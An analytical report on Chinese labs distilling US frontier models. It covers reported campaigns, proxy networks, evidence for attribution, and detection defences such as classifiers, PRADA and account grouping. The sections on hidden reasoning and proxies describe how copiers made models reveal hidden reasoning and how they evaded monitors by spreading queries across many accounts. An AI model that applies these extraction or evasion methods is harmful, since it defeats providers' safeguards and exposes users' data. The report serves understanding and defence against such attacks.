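A copier also benefits when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because the checks can be used to filter the teacher's traces and measure whether the student has improved. Legal advice and market analysis can't be checked this way, so the developer may mistake fluent text for good text, as the crowd workers did in 2023.

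Narrow targets also do well because, according to Lambert, distillation brings the largest gains in areas where a lab hasn't built its own training pipeline, a gap that data from the leading model can fill quickly. A lab that is strong in mathematics but weak at operating a web browser might therefore gain a great deal from browser data and almost nothing from mathematics data.

Broad knowledge transfers poorly. In the table, the 1.5B student reached 84% on MATH-500, fairly close to its teacher's 97%. On the four-option science questions, where guessing would score 25%, it scored only 34% against the teacher's 72%. Some of this difference arises because the student started as a model that Qwen had specialised for mathematics. But one would expect the pattern anyway, because a method of reasoning helps with many more problems than a single fact does, such as the boiling point of one compound.

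A copier who wanted the teacher's factual knowledge would have to ask about each fact, and could often find the same facts more cheaply on the web. Fine-tuning on facts the student doesn't already know can even do harm. For example, training it to write confidently that a treaty dates from 1648 may teach it to state dates confidently whether or not it knows them. That would help explain why imitation lowered the score on the Google questions in 2023.

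### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model trained only to imitate is unlikely to do better than the text it copies, except to the extent that the developer improves that text by discarding wrong answers. Reinforcement learning removes this limit because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher model would have written them.

Distillation can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's GRPO method has the model make several attempts at each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of solving a type of problem. Eight attempts will include at least one success only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). If distillation first raises the student's chance to 20%, that figure rises to about 83%. The student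 can then learn from most questions and keep improving without the teacher.

CNAS describes the same process as a flywheel. Fine-tuning lets a model solve more of the problems it is given in reinforcement learning, the new abilities improve the data for the next round of training, and each cycle starts with a more capable model. DeepSeek reported that its distilled students gained substantially from further reinforcement learning, though it left those results out of the paper. It also cautioned that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

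Lambert interprets the importance of reinforcement learning differently. Lambert had expected the controversy over distillation to die down because a copier still needs computing power for the student's own attempts. Lambert thinks Chinese labs have excellent systems for reinforcement learning despite their shortage of chips.

Lambert's example of a student passing its teacher is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which at one point overtook the larger Claude Opus. Lambert thinks this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus. This is weak evidence about copiers because Anthropic had complete access to the teacher. Lambert also notes that leading labs keep some models purely for generating data, so Sonnet may have overtaken the Opus that Anthropic sold without overtaking the model that taught it. An outsider is unlikely to pass the whole US frontier through distillation, as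 Lambert says, but nothing in the method rules out passing it in a particular skill.

### How far Chinese developers depend on distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of Chinese AI development and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. For several of these companies, the agencies listed the US models each had used and the skills it had sought. They said the companies had greatly shortened their development times and cut their costs. They argued that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the value of the data DeepSeek had taken.

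The agencies infer the central role of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence of how much the companies want the data, but they don't measure how much the data improved their models. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, to train R1 and its base model V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Both of those US models came out after mid-2025, so DeepSeek could not have used them to train the original R1, which it released in January 2025. DeepSeek updated its models several times, so the list may describe later versions. Older teachers on the list, such as GPT-4o, were available in time for the original.

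DeepSeek has answered part of the accusation. When R1 went through peer review at the journal *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages, which could include text written by other companies' AI. Their answer does not cover what DeepSeek did in 2026, when Anthropic says it detected a system for extracting Claude's reasoning. Alibaba has publicly denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank.

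CNAS makes the fullest public case that Chinese labs depend on copying. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they copied models without gaining much from it. It adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. China also has few firms that sell expert-written data and training tasks, which suggests that its labs get such material elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI has measured publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks.

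Companies' decision to copy frontier models is weaker evidence of a large capability gain than it seems. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions against the copiers, argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the companies went ahead because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value. But if the expected cost was that low, even a modest gain would have made copying worthwhile. Wildeford and Bearman also call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed".

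The volume of data collected is a rougher guide to how much a copier gains. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them collected by MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable. The data could therefore improve a model meaningfully. Even a third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI believes DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. That is about one order of magnitude, although CNAS, which makes the comparison, says a third would be larger "by orders of magnitude".

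Lambert still concluded that distillation was not crucial to what these labs could do after pre-training. Lambert says much of it is routine data processing that several APIs could handle. The labs use distillation largely as a substitute for chips, since getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. CNAS agrees that distillation saves Chinese labs scarce computing power, but sees this as a reason for alarm.

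Anthropic's later findings have weakened Lambert's argument. The company now attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for three labs. It says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, well beyond cleaning up existing text. Z.AI's traffic looks more like what Lambert described, since most of the three million exchanges in one ten-day period were used for cleaning, though the material being cleaned was largely reasoning already taken from Claude.

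Toner told the Senate that public information does not show how much distillation contributes. She groups the resources needed to build a model into algorithms, data and hardware, and distillation mainly supplies data. Chinese researchers also innovate, and some secrets leave US companies in other ways. Two weeks before she testified, hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US labs. Toner considers several of these other factors at least as important as distillation.

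The White House said in an April 2026 memo, quoted by Defense One (2026), that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This fits the experiments, in which students do best on the narrow, checkable tasks that benchmarks tend to contain. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memo, also called distillation a fragile foundation. He argued that copiers should lose confidence in their own models as providers get better at stopping distillation. His argument applies only to future models, because a student keeps what it has learned after the provider closes the copier's account.

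### Evidence that could separate these views

Comparing US and Chinese models does not show how the Chinese ones got their abilities. An SCSP index that combines more than 50 benchmarks puts the US lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The gap grew during a year in which, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling US models heavily. Distillation may still have helped, because US models were improving at the same time and the gap might otherwise have grown more. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation.

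The kinds of task on which Chinese models do well are not conclusive evidence either. CNAS observes that these models come closer to US models in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because technical skills are easy to distil, or because labs with limited resources concentrate on the skills that customers pay for. Lambert says that Chinese labs also approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look somewhat closer to US models than they are.

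A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders cannot do this because they lack access to the base model, the company's own data and the distilled data, and because the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers could run smaller versions of the test on open models. They would need to give the comparison model an equal amount of good data from another source, since the distilled model might otherwise do better just because it trained on more data. They would also need to test both models again after reinforcement learning, which could erase or multiply the early advantage. Even then, CNAS warns, results from tasks that take 10,000 tokens may not hold for tasks that take 10 million.

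Real-world events may provide an easier test. If a provider cut off access to one skill and a Chinese lab's progress on that skill then slowed while its other skills kept improving, that would be good evidence that the lab had depended on that access. However, copiers can switch the models they copy from, which makes such evidence harder to find. When Anthropic's safeguards frustrated Z.AI's attempt to collect cyber skills from Claude Fable, Z.AI moved to an older Claude model and to another US lab. Copies can also pass between Chinese labs, as CNAS notes, so a company that never used a US model may still benefit from one.

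tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what would happen to the gap if US companies deliberately slowed down. For that purpose it matters where an ability comes from. A lab that improves through its own research would keep going, while one that relies on American teachers would have less and less to learn from them. They consider the influence of distillation plausibly significant, and single it out because it seems more fixable than other routes, such as chip smuggling.

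### Dangerous abilities and missing safeguards

Anthropic says its research also found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and cyber operations, even if the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects. According to Anthropic, copiers capture general reasoning, which improves performance on tasks they never targeted.

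*s1* makes this explanation plausible. A base model may have been trained on much microbiology or computer security without being able to combine it into a long plan, and traces about other subjects might teach it to do so. If so, distillation would add little where the base model lacks the facts. But Anthropic did not say which student it trained, on how many exchanges, or how it measured the danger. It also did not compare the student with one that had learned to reason in another way. Any method that improves a model's reasoning could have the same effect, so the risk due to copying might be large or quite small.

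Anthropic also states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the student. For some safeguards this is true almost by definition. Providers ban accounts and run separate classifiers that block requests and responses about subjects such as building a more dangerous virus. These safeguards are not part of the text that a copier collects, and they do not apply when someone runs the student on their own computers.

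Claude writes its own refusals, so if a copier kept them in the training data, the student would probably learn to refuse some similar requests. But a copier has little reason to keep them, since a refusal contains no solution. If the student starts from a model that already refuses dangerous requests, distillation may make it refuse fewer of them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found that even fine-tuning on harmless instructions made chat models more likely to answer harmful ones.

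Kratsios's memo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, says that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Usually the student never had the teacher's protections, so there are none to remove, but its developer can add others. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, so at least one copier was using the teacher to help train in its own restrictions.

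The teacher's safeguards can still limit what a copier gets. A model that refuses to write a cyberattack gives the copier no example to train on, and Z.AI's retreat from Claude Fable suggests that refusals can protect a specific skill that a copier targets. They would not prevent the indirect route that Anthropic describes, in which harmless exchanges improve the student's general reasoning.

Wildeford and Bearman fear that unsafe copies will also make US companies less careful. Several developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models. If a capable copy with weak safeguards is freely available, a US company can argue that releasing a similar model adds little danger. Wildeford and Bearman give no example of this happening, and a company could make the same argument by pointing to a Chinese model built without distillation.

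## How large copying campaigns obtain their data

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese lab that wants to train on Claude's outputs has to go through an intermediary, use a false identity or buy text collected by someone else. Since February 2026, providers and US agencies have published a good deal about these methods, but much less about the evidence for their accounts.

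### Proxy services and shared subscriptions

Anthropic says copiers generally reach Claude through proxy services, which are resellers that pass customers' requests to a model through accounts they control. These services, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and also use API keys stolen from real companies.

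A proxy service spreads requests over so many accounts that banning one has little effect. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic. After a ban, new accounts appeared within hours, according to Just Security, an online forum on national security law. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a reserve pool. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 on a November post by OpenAI, says the company now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in coordinated networks each week.

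Many customers use proxy services for purposes other than distillation. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that used such a reseller to run fake profiles on its dating apps, with Claude writing about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. This is nearly six times the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi's distillation campaign over 20 days. Heavy use through a proxy is therefore poor evidence of distillation unless the content of the requests also points to it.

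The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes other routes, including cloud companies that sell leading models to their own business customers and aggregators that offer many companies' models through one interface. The agencies say that aggregators automatically obscure information about the user, which leaves the model's owner with less to investigate. Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription normally has a flat monthly price, so further requests cost the copier nothing until the account reaches its limit. If a provider blocks one route, the copiers' software automatically switches to another.

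### Transcripts that someone else collected

A copier can obtain a teacher's outputs without querying the teacher. The operator of a proxy service can read everything that passes through it, and Anthropic says operators often save their users' exchanges without permission and sell them. SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, used transcripts from outside data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had reached Claude through third-party applications or routing services.

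Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime and would struggle to produce one, because its servers don't record sales between other companies. Bans also can't stop a buyer that has no account. Only a protection in the text itself, such as a watermark, could still have an effect after a sale.

Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to harvest training data, which is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. A reseller might sell only American models because Chinese customers can't buy them directly, and anyone reselling them against their owners' terms has a reason to hide their involvement.

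### Customers' requests relayed to a rival

Labs with popular models can collect realistic tasks from their customers' requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. It saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training.

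When people used DeepSeek's models through coding tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, DeepSeek similarly passed some of their requests to Claude Opus. Its software looked for signs of these tools in incoming requests.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, then replayed the saved sessions to Claude to generate training data. Most of the replaying began as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to collect sessions worth replaying. The timing is the only evidence Anthropic published for this motive, and companies also offer free trials for ordinary reasons.

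Relayed requests are hard for a provider to recognise because real customers wrote them. They also expose the data of people who never chose to use Claude. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought the model was Kimi, revealed internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies. DeepSeek relayed requests from an IT operator working with Russian defence data, and these included credentials for a government database. Xiaomi's sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Anthropic thinks these practices probably break privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service, which is a separate objection from any to distillation itself.

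### The reported campaigns

The table lists the campaigns for which providers have published figures. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), a news article on the company's September post. Google published its figure in a threat report in early 2026.

| Company accused | Reported by | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Main target |
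|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the same 24,000 | Tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, coding, long tasks |
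| Moonshot | Anthropic, September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Anthropic, September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Responses to saved coding sessions |
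| Not named | Google, early 2026 | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Gemini's reasoning |
| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | OpenAI, September | July 2026 | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | 4,000 on those days, 15,000 by 28 July | Hidden reasoning |

Ranking the campaigns by their totals is misleading because the totals cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks average about 860,000 a day. Moonshot's total is almost twice as large, but its daily average is only about 250,000. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day and peaked at nearly 3 million.

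Growth is equally hard to judge from the table. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek rose about eightyfold between February and September, but Anthropic also improved its detection in those months. Some of the increase may be copying it would previously have missed.

OpenAI's figure of four prompts per user is hard to compare with Anthropic's much larger figures. OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted one pattern of extraction on two days, whereas Anthropic's totals appear to cover much more of each company's traffic.

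### What counts as a distillation exchange

Exchanges can vary widely in how much work they contain. When a model repairs a program, each step, such as opening a file or running a test, can take a separate exchange, because the customer's software sends the result back in a new request. Fixing one bug might take a hundred exchanges, each repeating much of the conversation so far. At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent about 860 requests a day. No one could type that many, but a programming agent might need them for only a few long tasks. A hundred million exchanges could therefore contain far fewer than a hundred million useful examples.

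Some of the counted exchanges may never have become training data. Moonshot used relayed requests to serve its customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of them. Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and to research model designs. This work helps a competitor, but it is closer to hiring a programmer than to distillation. Anthropic does not say whether its totals exclude it.

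Even its most detailed figures are hard to interpret. Over ten days in June, it counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the system that Z.AI used to extract and clean Claude's reasoning. It also attributed three million exchanges, mostly for cleaning, to Z.AI in the same period, but does not explain how the two figures are related.

The totals also omit anything Anthropic failed to detect and the transcripts that copiers bought, so the true volume of copied material could be higher or lower than the table shows.

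### How quickly MiniMax changed teachers

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic then launched a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Changing models is technically trivial, since each request names the model that should answer it. But to switch so quickly, MiniMax must already have had prompts, accounts and a system for processing responses that it could use with a new teacher. It seems to have treated collection as a permanent operation instead of building one dataset from one model. Safeguards that a provider adds a few weeks after a launch would therefore leave the first weeks of output unprotected.

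The switch doesn't prove that MiniMax was distilling, because many ordinary customers also move to a new model on its first day. More than half of MiniMax's traffic stayed on the older model, perhaps because it was cheaper or good enough for some of the work, but Anthropic does not say why.

### What the US agencies allege

In an advisory published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The teacher models included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic's September counts for five companies total about 190 million exchanges, so the agencies' totals are at best loose lower bounds.

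They say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. They also say that Alibaba tried to copy skills including software engineering and customer-service dialogue, and that StepFun used a range of Claude and GPT-5 models to improve its Step 4 model's coding. According to them, MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

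Of the twelve models the agencies list as DeepSeek's teachers, eight, and probably nine, came out too late to have been used to train the original R1. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, along with "GPT-4 Mini" if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, the two Gemini 2.5 models in March and April, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The probable ninth is "GPT-4 Nano", which is likely GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

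DeepSeek could have trained the updated R1 of May 2025 on Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5 data. It kept updating the V3 line until the end of the year, so it could even have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 data for V3.2, released in December. That would mean the collection continued well past mid-2025, contrary to the dates in the advisory.

The mistake leaves little support for the idea that the January 2025 version of R1 learned its reasoning from American models, though it does not clear DeepSeek. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not reasoning models, and the list does not include OpenAI's o1, the obvious reasoning model to copy in late 2024.

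Other entries raise similar doubts. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as one of the teachers for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Again, a later update might explain this. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model whose licence lets anyone download it and train on its outputs, so distilling it would not have been unauthorised.

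The agencies' and Anthropic's accounts also differ on Claude Fable. Anthropic says only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it mentions Fable only in its account of Z.AI. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus. Neither side has explained the difference, but the agencies may have had data from another period, or from a reseller or cloud platform that Anthropic could not observe.

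### How the accusers identified the copiers

Investigators can often show that a group of accounts has a single operator without knowing who the operator is. In February, Anthropic reported that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. This is good evidence of a single operator, but that operator could have been a proxy service rather than DeepSeek.

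Anthropic identified the companies using internet addresses, metadata (the information that accompanies a request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. A match with a named employee is strong evidence if the details are distinctive enough, but Anthropic has not published those details. Timing is much weaker evidence, because AI companies release models so often that some traffic would coincide with a launch by chance.

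Shared proxy services make it harder to attribute requests to a particular company. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Assigning every request from those accounts to Alibaba would overstate Alibaba's total, so Anthropic had to sort individual requests rather than whole accounts. It does not describe how it did this or how often it might have been wrong.

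Some of Anthropic's findings, such as which Qwen versions used the collected data and why Z.AI's employees gave up on Fable, are too specific to have come from network records alone. One likely explanation is that the labs used Claude to write code and documents for their copying projects, and so sent Anthropic the evidence themselves. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If Anthropic has similar material from the other labs, its case is much stronger than one based on IP addresses.

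Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns. For the dating-app operation in the same report, Anthropic published web domains and a network address that others could investigate, but it published nothing comparable for these campaigns. Withholding the logs is reasonable, because they contain other people's private data and copiers could learn from them which signals lead to detection. An independent auditor could still examine the logs without making them public.

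OpenAI has published even less to support its attribution. It says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a core cluster of the July activity, and that it doesn't know whether the rest was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI declined to give more information, citing security.

Anthropic's findings give OpenAI's claim some support. Both companies describe an unusual technique for recovering hidden reasoning, and Anthropic says Moonshot used it on Claude. But DeepSeek used it too, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so the technique alone isn't enough to identify the company responsible. The two accounts may not be fully independent, because US labs share information about such attacks.

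The general claim that Chinese labs copy US models on a large scale has support beyond the providers' own statements, since it fits the remarks of the former ByteDance engineer and the Fudan University researcher mentioned earlier. The totals for each company, however, depend almost entirely on Anthropic's unpublished records.

### Denials and objections

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In April, after the White House accused mostly Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. This broad denial does not address specific allegations, such as the allegation that Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot could respond to that allegation by letting an outsider inspect its server records. Some Chinese commentary does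 not deny the practice, such as 新智元, which calls distillation a grey area that everyone in the industry tacitly understands.

Critics also object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, treats the February accusations as part of a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens any claim that training on text without its owner's permission is theft, but it doesn't make the reported events less likely or excuse using stolen credit cards or sending customers' private data to another company.

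The accusers also have a commercial and political interest in being believed. Chinese labs offer cheap or free models that compete with theirs, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have used distillation to argue for export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. In February, Anthropic argued that the rapid progress of Chinese labs does not prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress comes from American models. It added that the controls also limit distillation, because doing it on a large scale requires advanced chips.

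That last step is weak as it stands. The teacher runs on the provider's chips, so the copier needs very little computing power to query it. The copier needs chips later, to train the student. If distillation also reduces the computing power needed for training, as Lambert and CNAS believe, it partly undermines the chip controls that Anthropic wants to strengthen. The evidence would then support better enforcement against copying more directly than tighter limits on chips.

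Anthropic has also urged the United States to penalise Chinese labs, in a letter to lawmakers quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The letter noted that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and American operations. A company that wants such penalties has reason to choose the largest count it can defend and to publish it when it will help its case. But inventing whole campaigns would be far riskier, particularly once US agencies and other companies had begun to compare records.

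The US government's interest in acting against Chinese companies has conflicted with its trade interests. The White House issued its April memo shortly before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing, where Axios expected him to seek economic concessions. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. According to Lawfare, the administration did not go through with the plan, and the wider trade relationship with China complicates action against individual companies.

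## Detecting copying in query traffic

A provider has to recognise copying before it can ban the copier or alter the responses the copier receives. It can examine a single request, everything one account has sent, or the behaviour of many accounts together. Examining many requests or accounts reveals copying that a single request doesn't, but it requires the provider to keep more data about honest users.

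### Requests for hidden reasoning

Providers use classifiers to estimate whether individual requests are attempts to extract training material. The clearest sign is an attempt to draw out reasoning that the provider hides. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Another copier told Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages.

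Anthropic's current classifier works in two stages and blocks both kinds of request, according to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's defences. Its false positive rate is below 0.1%, which can still affect many people on a large service. If honest customers sent 100 million requests a day (an invented figure), a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly block 100,000 of those requests. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests, so honest customers occasionally pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

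Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The estimate covers several defences together, so it doesn't show how much the classifier contributes. It also can't include copying that Anthropic fails to detect.

A classifier trained to spot reasoning extraction will miss a copier who only wants finished answers, such as repaired programs. Requests for reasoning are also often innocent. The Frontier Model Forum's list of copiers' methods includes asking a model to write out its working, improve a draft chain of thought and explain how it graded an answer, but a teacher preparing a marking scheme might ask for the same things.

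### What one account's queries reveal

An account's history gives the provider more evidence, including how much it sends, how repetitive its requests are and how narrow a set of skills they cover. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, and for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed. Immediate heavy use is suspicious because most people try a service before relying on it, whereas a copier replacing a banned account already has its software running.

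*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known test that looks at what an account asks rather than how much. The test predates today's chatbots and was designed to protect image classifiers. Copiers of these models often started with a few real images and made many more by altering them slightly. PRADA measures how far each new image is from the nearest similar one the same client has already sent. For honest clients, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A copier's altered images tend to lie at the same few distances from earlier ones, which produces spikes in the distribution.

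PRADA measures the difference with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

*W* = (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *d*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)².

Here *d*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, *d̄* is their mean, and *a*ᵢ are fixed weights based on the expected spacing of a sorted normal sample. *W* is close to 1 for normal data and lower for other data. For example, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 give a *W* of about 0.99, while 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 give about 0.55. In practice, PRADA needs far more than five queries. It discards outliers and flags a client whose *W* falls below a threshold.

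PRADA works only if the copier's queries are artificial in this way. *D-ADD* (Mei et al., 2025), a later defence, calls the gap between PRADA's scores for honest and malicious queries "subtle". *ES Attack* (2020) trained a copy on images generated from random noise, and PRADA detected none of the 300,000 images checked.

Someone copying a language model can send it ordinary questions from public collections. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applied PRADA's original method to text and found that it flagged 51.6% of honest users' query streams and 49.0% of copiers', which is no better than flagging accounts at random.

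Spreading the queries over many accounts also makes copying harder to detect, because no account sends enough to look unusual. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* criticises PRADA and two defences from 2025, QUEEN and D-ADD, on these grounds, since all three judge each account separately. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated campaigns of 50 accounts that each sent about 33 queries a week, as many as a typical user. Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught at most 1% of them.

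### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

Even an accurate detector will flag more honest users than copiers if copiers are rare. For example, if 1,000 of a hypothetical service's one million accounts belong to copiers, a detector that catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest users.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 1,000 | 950 |
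| Honest users | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, or about 8.7%, belong to copiers. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten honest customers for each copier. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of honest customers flagged to 999, which is still just over half of all flagged accounts.

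Linking accounts into groups can help much more. Suppose the provider sorts accounts into groups of 100 that share payment details or internet addresses, and the copiers fill ten of these groups. The detector will flag about 95 accounts in each copying group and one in a typical honest group. If the provider investigates only groups with at least ten flags, it will find all ten copying groups, and each honest group will have less than a one in ten million chance of being investigated.

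This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes within a group are unrelated, which is often untrue. If a company's staff all run the same test on a model, the detector may flag all of them. With 20 such companies among the 9,990 honest groups, the provider would have 30 groups to investigate, a third of them copiers. That share is still much better than 8.7%, and 30 cases are few enough for people to examine.

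Grouping accounts also lets a provider combine evidence that is too weak to act on alone. Say a certain kind of request is 1.1 times as likely to come from a copier as from an honest user. One such request hardly changes the initial odds of 1 to 999. If 100 of them were independent evidence about the same operator, they would multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and make copying about 93% likely. But if they came from 100 accounts, the provider could combine them only if it knew the accounts belonged together. The same reasoning explains why Anthropic's data-analyst prompt looked suspicious only across many coordinated accounts.

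### Linking accounts by their infrastructure and timing

Shared payment methods, internet addresses and prompt templates are the most direct links between accounts. The fixed instruction in Alibaba's requests is one such template, and unrelated customers would be unlikely to send the same one. Anthropic tries to trace linked accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one by one.

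Copiers can hide many of these links. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. The timing of requests is harder to disguise. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) links accounts using only when each request arrives and when its answer finishes.

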